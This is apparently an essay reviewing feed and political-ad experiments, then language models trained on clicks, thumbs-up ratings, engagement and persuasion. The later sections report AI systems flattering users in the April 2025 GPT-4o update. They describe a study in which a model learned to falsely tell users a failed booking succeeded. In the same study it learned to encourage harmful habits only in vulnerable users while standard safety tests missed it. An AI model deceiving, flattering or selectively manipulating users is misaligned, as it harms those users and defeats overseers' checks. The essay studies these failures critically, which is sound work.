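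Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. The criticism applies most strongly to the findings about what people saw. It also limits the findings about attitudes, because for part of the experiment the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. They might have found a difference in attitudes with the ordinary algorithm, but Bagchi and colleagues' data don't show that they would have.

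### Six weeks without political ads

The Meta project also tested the effect of political ads. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the last six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random group with other ads. For another set of Facebook users, it removed only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters.

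Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, although half saw about nine or fewer. Removing political ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout, donations, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate. Removing only the targeted ads made no clear difference either.

These null results are informative because the samples were large. The confidence intervals rule out any effect on affective polarization above 0.043 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so six weeks of ads can't have raised it by more than about two years' growth.

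More of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations (46%) than tried to persuade (26%). Most went to people who already supported the campaign's party, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how campaigns used Facebook in 2020 than of what a persuasive campaign could achieve there. It also covered only the end of a presidential race, when few people were still open to persuasion.

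The results don't show that the ads were a waste of money, because ads could be well worth buying and still have no visible effect on the country's politics. Allcott and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, which is far above the five votes a campaign would gain at $200 per vote, the figure in Hewitt and colleagues' simulations.

Campaigns had tested some of these ads, so this experiment is more relevant to message testing than the feed experiments are. But Meta removed tested and untested ads together. If all the ads combined had almost no effect on polarization, the improvements from testing are unlikely to have had a large one, at least on these users in those weeks. To isolate the effect of testing, researchers would have to randomly assign campaigns to test their messages or not, then compare the voters each campaign reached. None of the feed or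 ad experiments did this, so the claim that message testing causes polarization remains an inference.

### Experiments that found a shift

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change to people's feeds without Meta's cooperation. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

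After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed users' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.1 degrees and seeing more lowered it by 2.5, though about three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but effects in both directions make chance a less likely explanation.

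Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more of both emotions when they saw additional hostile posts. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not get more than moderate ones. These results are encouraging for platforms that want to reduce hostility without losing users. They also complicate the idea that hostility itself increases engagement, since an algorithm might promote hostile posts mainly because they are political. However, a study of this size could have missed a small effect on engagement.

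Another independent experiment tested X's algorithm without altering it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers assigned feeds at random within both groups, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

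Turning on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and inflation. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their partisanship and affective polarization did not change. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

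Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, people who turned it on moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, while those who turned it off moved 0.02, also to the right. The margin of error for the second estimate is below 0.05, which rules out a full reversal.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. Those who turned it on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who turns off the algorithm after years of use may still read the accounts it introduced. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that make them respond differently.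 The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

X's algorithm favored popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while posts from news organizations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. The experiment can't establish how much of this came from optimizing for engagement and how much from other choices by the company. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm promoted right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation.

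### Why the results differ

The experiments changed feeds in different ways. A chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and these effects may have canceled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to cause hostility, which gave them a better chance of finding an effect.

Researchers also asked about different attitudes. Both Gauthier and colleagues and the Meta team found no effect on affective polarization, which is hard to change in a few weeks. Opinions about a foreign leader or a new criminal case are probably easier to change, because people have had less time to form them. Timing may also matter, since Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people in the feed and again the day after the experiment, whereas the Meta team looked for effects over up to three months.

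The result from X suggests another reason for the null result on Facebook. Participants in the Meta experiment had already been using the algorithm, so it would have influenced whom both groups followed. If that explanation is right, leaving a platform should have a larger effect than changing its feed, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized.

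The evidence from 2020 is less clear. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports an experiment in which deactivation reduced political participation (mostly online) and knowledge of general news. Deactivating Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump, but that estimate did not meet the significance threshold set in advance. This fits the explanation based on whom people follow, though leaving Facebook also changes many other things about a person's day.

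The effects on polarization may also be similar in size, although only one of the two studies detected a shift. Allcott and colleagues ruled out that political ads increased polarization by more than about two years of its long-term trend. Piccardi and colleagues reported an effect of about three years, with a confidence interval from a fifth of a year to nearly six years. The comparison is loose because the first team measured the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, and the second measured only warmth toward opponents. Still, an effect of one year would be consistent with both results.

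### Trust in targeted and tested messages

Allcott and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which more than three-quarters of Americans said it was unacceptable for social media companies to use data to target political ads. More than half said the companies should not allow political ads at all, so some of the objection was probably to the ads themselves. The survey does not show whether people lose trust in a candidate when they learn that the candidate's ads were targeted this way.

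People who learn that an ad is aimed at them may still respond to it. In a study by Carrella and colleagues, pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of ads matched to personality. A campaign may be hurt more when people see a message aimed at someone else. For example, non-Latinos gave lower ratings to a candidate who had promised to represent Latinos. But they were reacting to the promise and may not have thought about targeting.

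Hiding targeted ads from voters for six weeks had no detectable effect on how legitimate they thought the 2020 election was. If the ads made voters feel that the election was being manipulated, removing them might have made it seem more legitimate. But people who distrust targeting probably know that it goes on whether or not they see the ads, and hiding the ads would not change that.

This evidence concerns targeting, and people may feel differently about testing. A campaign can compare three versions of an ad without knowing anything about the people who will see it, so the objection about personal data doesn't apply. People could still dislike that a politician chose a phrase because it scored well. A survey experiment could measure this reaction by showing everyone the same speech and telling a random half that the speaker had tested the wording.

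Clickbait poses a similar problem for news outlets, because a headline test can't detect whether readers feel misled and think less of the outlet afterward. Upworthy's clicks may have declined because readers stopped trusting its headlines, or only because they got bored. To distinguish these explanations, a publisher would have to show some readers clickbait and others plain headlines for several months, then ask both groups how much they trusted the site.

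In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro gave a different reason to distrust tested messages. They argued that politicians more often decide on a policy first, influenced by activists, donors and their own beliefs, and then use polls and focus groups to find words that will win support for it, a practice they called "crafted talk". The usual complaint about polling is that politicians use it to find out what voters want and then adopt those positions. Jacobs and Shapiro's main cases were Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994 and the Republican Congress that followed. They allowed that politicians pay more attention to public opinion as an election approaches.

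Jacobs and Shapiro argued that message testing can make politicians less responsive, because a politician who can find a popular way to describe an unpopular policy has less need to change it. They thought that such messaging, along with news coverage of the strategy behind it, encouraged the public to distrust politics. Their evidence came from case studies and historical trends, so it can't show that polling caused the distrust.

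Recent campaigns partly fit Jacobs and Shapiro's argument that politicians use opinion research to sell policies they have already chosen. Democrats had already decided to oppose the 2025 budget bill when they tested messages about it. But tests can also influence which issues politicians talk about, as when Trump's advisers urged senators to emphasize health care. A party that keeps returning to popular subjects is responding to the public in a limited way, even if its policies stay the same. Jeff Hauser made the opposite complaint about Future Forward, because he thought Democrats were basing their positions on tests. Both criticisms could be accurate about different politicians.

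### What individual-level experiments miss

All of these experiments compare groups of people living in the same country at the same time, so they cannot measure anything that affects the groups equally, including changes in what politicians and publishers write.

Suppose politicians respond to engagement ranking by increasing attacks from 10% to 13% of their posts, and the algorithm then raises attacks to 15% of the politicians' posts that users see. An experiment that gives some users a chronological feed will measure only the two-point difference between 15% and 13%. It will miss the three points that came from politicians changing their behavior, because those attacks appear in both feeds. The complaints from European parties after Facebook's 2018 ranking change suggest that such adaptation can happen.

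Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their comparison and note that the long-term effect on content could be larger than the one they measured. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how ranking and user behavior influence each other over time. Such a model can show how a small bias might grow, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions about how people behave.

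Effects on people outside the experiment are also hard to measure. As in the survey experiments that Shenker-Osorio criticizes, a message can reach both the treatment and control groups through the news or conversation. A calmer feed might make participants more pleasant to argue with, but nobody surveyed the people they argued with.

Researchers can capture some of these effects by assigning whole neighborhoods to see ads or not, but this leaves fewer units to compare. Allcott and colleagues list a 2018 experiment that compared 853 Florida precincts. Its estimate of votes gained per 1,000 ad views had a standard error of about 8, compared with about 0.2 in their own study. The precinct experiment could have included the effects of conversations between neighbors, but it was too imprecise to detect them unless they were very large.

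Slow changes are even harder to detect. Affective polarization grows by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.0024 in six weeks. Even if political ads on Facebook had caused all of that growth, removing them for six weeks would have had only about one-eighteenth of the largest effect within Allcott and colleagues' confidence interval. Election ads are not spread evenly over the year, but even a full year's growth in those six weeks would fall within the interval. The experiment therefore rules out a large, sudden jump in polarization, but not a gradual contribution over many years.

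Small effects don't necessarily add up over time. The anger Piccardi and colleagues measured in the feed had disappeared by the final survey, and people may get used to hostile posts. Studies that follow the public for decades can observe slow change, but they have no control group. Affective polarization had been rising for about 25 years before Facebook existed, so its later rise can't show what feeds or tested messages added.

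## Language models trained on clicks and approval

Meta already had the results of many message tests when it trained a language model to write better ads. Advertisers on Facebook could enter several texts for the same ad, and Facebook recorded how often people clicked on each one. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these records, which had once helped to pick winning ads, to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text.

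### From ad tests to an ad writer

AdLlama is a language model for an ad-writing tool that Meta released in November 2023. An advertiser types an ad, a language model suggests new versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run. Meta trained the tool's first model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to imitate ads that a larger model had rewritten under instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". It also trained a later version on rewrites by contractors. Neither model's training data included which ads people clicked.

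Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of human-written texts that advertisers had run with the same image, title and targeting settings, and marked the text with the higher click rate as preferred. Facebook users thus did the job that paid labelers do in RLHF, and thousands of them could rate a single text by clicking or not. Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs. They also trained one to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

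The reward model then trained the ad writer to maximize the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL − *α* × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the prompt containing the advertiser's text, *y* is the model's new version and *r* is the reward model's score. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from those of the original model. The last term is the ad's length, and *β* and *α* set the sizes of the two penalties. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads. Longer headlines had also got more clicks at Upworthy, so the click data may have favored length, but reward models can also develop a length bias on their own.

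Some of the training pairs may have been poor message tests, because Facebook's delivery system can show two texts to different groups of people even when their targeting settings are identical. The reward model would then have been trained on differences in clicks that came from the audience as if they came from the wording.

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the newer imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (*p* = 0.03), about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

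Advertisers could ignore AdLlama's suggestions, so the 6.7% increase in click rate is the effect of offering the model, and the effect on ads that used its text may have been larger. However, advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of ads. Facebook favors the versions that perform best, so having more versions could have raised the click rate even if the average text was no better. The comparison between advertisers doesn't separate the effect of better text from the effect of more versions.

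Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, measured clicks, views and the number of ads and variations. They acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for sales, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They did not measure whether the ads were accurate, or whether people who clicked were later glad they had. If AdLlama had learned to exaggerate what a product does, and this drew more clicks, they would have recorded an improvement. Advertisers had to approve each text, which offers some protection, but they also have an interest in getting clicks.

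The paper recommends the method for other purposes, including rewriting public messages about vaccination. A health agency that tried this with click data would get a model that writes messages people click on, but those messages might not persuade anyone to be vaccinated.

### When the click data are noisy

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba that learned from live tests of its own model's writing, whereas AdLlama learned from a single batch of old results. Qwen 2.5, a model about the same size as AdLlama, wrote titles for products on a large shopping platform. The platform showed users either a title from the model or the human-written one, with equal probability, and recorded their clicks.

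In their first attempt, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 pairs in which a machine-written title had beaten the human-written one, but the trained model's titles won only 42.1% of their contests with human-written titles. The team attributed this to noise, because most products had too few views for their click rates to be reliable. Models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better of two titles 52.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while those trained on products with more than 500 views did so 57.6% of the time.

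A model trained on titles that won with few views learns mostly from luck, which is the winner's curse again. Suppose one title has a true click rate of 3.3% and another 3.0%. Ignoring ties, the better title will get more clicks only about 55% of the time if each gets 100 views, and about 89% of the time if each gets 10,000.

Chen and colleagues responded by giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in clicks, and by running every test twice in parallel. A pair got full weight if the same title won both times and half weight if it didn't. They also gave the model more varied examples to imitate. The final system raised the click rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%, compared with human-written titles. The gain is much smaller than AdLlama's, but the comparison was harder, since AdLlama was compared with another model. As at Meta, the reported results cover clicks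 and revenue but don't show whether shoppers got what the titles led them to expect.

### A chatbot selected for longer conversations

Chatbot developers can measure engagement in another way, by how long users keep talking, because interested users continue the conversation. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company and its collaborators used users' behavior to make these conversations longer.

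The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that was modest even then. The team first trained it on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then labeled its replies automatically, counting a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a certain number of messages, and unengaging otherwise. The team trained a small reward model to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

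The method Irvine and colleagues used is closer to message testing than to RLHF. They showed users only the replies that the reward model scored highest and did not retrain the chatbot on those scores, so it kept writing the same kinds of replies.

In A/B tests, the best versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Another way to label replies was to see whether the user had pressed the button that asks for a different one. Three reward models, each trained to predict something different, had these effects compared with no reward model:

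| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back a month later, so the choice of engagement measure affects which replies are selected. Approval ratings were less useful to Chai. About 84% of the replies that users rated got the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

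The broad result is believable because the tests were randomized and each group in the month-long experiments had at least 10,000 new users. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the paper still contains placeholders for missing numbers. It treats longer conversations and return visits as signs that people enjoy the app, but it includes no measure of whether they were better off, so a lonely person who can't stop talking to a chatbot would count as a success. The paper is now mainly of historical interest as an early account of a company selecting a chatbot's replies for engagement. GPT-J is much weaker than current models, and a stronger model would give the reward model better replies to choose from.

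### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot trained on approval is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update reached all users on April 25, 2025. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

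The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it did not require models to be tested for it before release. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good scores, and it chose to release the update.

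Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

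OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account added that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI employees emphasized different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with a version that lacked the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

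Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss it. If they are right, the warning was clearer than the company's account suggests.

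The investigation also found that the March version OpenAI restored was itself too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. It came before the new reward signal, so the signal can't have created the problem and more likely strengthened a tendency produced by earlier training.

The people in the A/B test probably did like the new model, at least during the test. But a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and a compliment that pleases someone the first time may irritate them by the twentieth. The people who complained online may also have differed from the average user.

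### Return visits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and chose a handful for live testing. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH on April 25.

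As far as this evidence shows, OpenAI used return visits to help choose which finished model to release, and thumbs-up ratings to help train the candidates. Choosing a release this way is a form of message testing in which the messages are whole chatbots. Both measures can favor flattery, so a company that uses them together will tend to train models to flatter and then pick the one that flatters most, unless something else in the process counts against flattery.

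Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the reporters that OpenAI looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People often do return to things because they are useful, but they also return to things that flatter them or that they have come to depend on, and a count of return visits can't show why they came back.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings.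 According to the article, OpenAI's internal dashboards had shown a significant increase in daily use from training on these signals, and Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects.

So OpenAI did not conclude from the episode that it should stop learning from users' reactions. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it has found a way to learn from them safely, because the company does not publish its reward signals or their weights.

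When OpenAI set February 13, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4o, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people and reported that many were protesting, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. These complaints suggest that newer models flatter less, but they come from the people most attached to the old one, so they can't replace a measurement of flattery.

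### How training amplifies a slight preference

A reward model learns whatever its raters tend to prefer, including qualities they would not defend if asked. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to an accurate one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, cite this research as some evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but add that it was still unclear how much comes from RLHF and how much from pretraining on general text.

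Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are equally good except that one flatters the user, and they choose the flattering answer 55% of the time. A reward model of the usual kind will learn to give flattery a bonus of about 0.2 points, which is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45. Now suppose developers train a language model to maximize its reward minus *β* times the KL penalty, as Meta did, but without the penalty for length. If training reaches the optimum, then

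new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(bonus / *β*)

If the model flattered users in 10% of its answers before training, the odds of flattery were 1 to 9. Training with a drift penalty of *β* = 0.05 multiplies those odds by about 55, so the model then flatters users in 86% of its answers. With a stronger penalty of *β* = 0.2, it flatters them in only 23%.

Choosing messages one at a time amplifies a slight preference much less than training on a reward model does, because a single test is usually too noisy to detect the preference, as with Upworthy readers' preference for negative words. A reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons, so it can pick up a preference too small for any editor to notice. Training then applies that preference to every answer the language model writes.

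The calculation assumes that the reward includes no penalty for flattery, but developers do include signals that should penalize it. Suppose one of these signals subtracts 0.2 points for flattery, which cancels the bonus and keeps the rate at 10%. If the developers then halve the weight of that signal, a net bonus of 0.1 points remains, and with *β* at 0.05 the rate rises to 45%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that its changes had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. The numbers are invented, but they show how an update that looks minor could have a noticeable effect.

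Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, emphasize a different weakness of ratings, that people give them too early. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can say at once whether the answer was pleasant, but may need months to find out whether it was good advice. They argue that training on immediate ratings therefore teaches models to confuse sympathy with endorsement. They ask developers to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. The paper reports no new experiment.

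Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of advice appear late, that few users report them, and that a developer can't easily tell which of many answers caused them. Immediate ratings are plentiful, and each applies to a particular answer. OpenAI said after the April update that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it would face the same difficulties.

### Learning which users to manipulate

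People differ in how they react to flattery and bad advice, and a model trained on users' ratings might learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developers had trained to be safe. The model talked with simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to write more answers like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like the others, and repeated the cycle several times.

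The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, the user asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users asked political questions, and the model inferred their opinions and learned to agree strongly, even when those opinions were extreme.

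The fourth kind resembled therapy. Simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. At first all users did this, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users vulnerable and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful behavior while still giving the others appropriate advice. It could distinguish them by the description of the user that began each conversation, which might imply that the person was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that users were gullible.

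Training the model on feedback from simulated users produced microtargeting, although nobody built an audience model or chose an audience. GPT-4 in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment received no such feedback on its attempts, and it was no more persuasive when given personal details. The comparison is loose, since their experiment measured changes of opinion and the other study measured simulated users' approval.

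Ordinary checks could easily miss such behavior. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Average ratings would go up, so they wouldn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

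The researchers tried to prevent the problem by adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations it led the trained model to replace lies with subtler tactics, such as asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

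Language models played the users in this experiment, and some were instructed to reward bad answers. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist and it can recognize them. It does not show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, or how easily a chatbot could recognize them. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

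A study by Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF could lead models to mislead real human evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. But a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Ordinary users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so training on their ratings gives a model more opportunity to target individuals.

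Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the behavior is not limited to Llama. These are all small models from 2024. More capable models are probably better at recognizing vulnerable people from what they write, but their developers also have better tools for detecting harmful answers, and this experiment can't show which would matter more.

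### Training for warmth

Approval may make models less accurate even if raters reward only a friendly tone and never a false statement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how a friendlier tone affects accuracy. They had chatbots' answers from real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, to imitate the warmer answers, without any feedback from users or raters. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of 1,617 conversations.

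The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 points on all four sets of questions.) The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, for example by suggesting London when asking for the capital of France.

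Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth was responsible in several ways. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept most of their general ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. In the earlier version of the study, instructing two models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

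The researchers suggest that this happens because warmth often goes together with avoiding contradiction in the human writing that models learn from, so a model that learns more of one may produce more of the other. If so, raters who reward a kind tone could unintentionally make a model less accurate. This inference combines two findings from separate experiments, since Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on ratings, but it suggests that developers should take changes in tone seriously. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about GPT-4o's tone and style than about sycophancy, and the two may have been connected.

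Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. However, a later paper, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), reports that warmth training made models easier to trick into producing harmful answers. The difference may come from how hard each team tried to trick the models, or from the training data.

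Cheung and Yang also asked whether the loss of safety is unavoidable or comes from the training examples. They rewrote the users' side of the conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies. This method did better in experiments on four models, which suggests that a model can learn to be kind without giving in to users, provided its training examples include disagreeable ones.

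## Language models trained to persuade or to win an audience

Developers can also select a language model's answers by how much they change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with 19 language models changed opinions on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The researchers then used some of the results to make the models more persuasive.

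Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The participants were paid crowd workers who could stop after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or nine minutes. A conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all the versions the researchers tried.

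### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The researchers built a reward model from 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o. They knew how persuasive each conversation had been, so they could train a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict its effect on the participant's opinion.

They then used this reward model in new conversations. Each time the participant wrote something, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment) to the conversation so far. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

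Chai Research had used much the same method to keep users talking. In both cases, the scores did not change the model that wrote the replies.

On two open models, a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, the reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3, an improvement of about a third. On commercial models from OpenAI and xAI, it added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. This fits the formula for picking a winning ad, in which the gain shrinks as the candidates become more alike.

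The reward model raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made the Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. They may be right, but the small model relied on a tuned copy of GPT-4o to score every draft. The researchers had tuned that copy through OpenAI's service, using tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

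The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this had no detectable effect on the models' persuasiveness. They did not try reinforcement learning against the reward model, which can amplify a slight preference far more than choosing among a dozen drafts does. The 2.32 points are therefore a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with full training.

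Personalization added little. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained them on conversations labeled with personal details, and built a reward model that used those details. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The effect is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), but earlier, smaller studies of tailored messages could easily have missed it.

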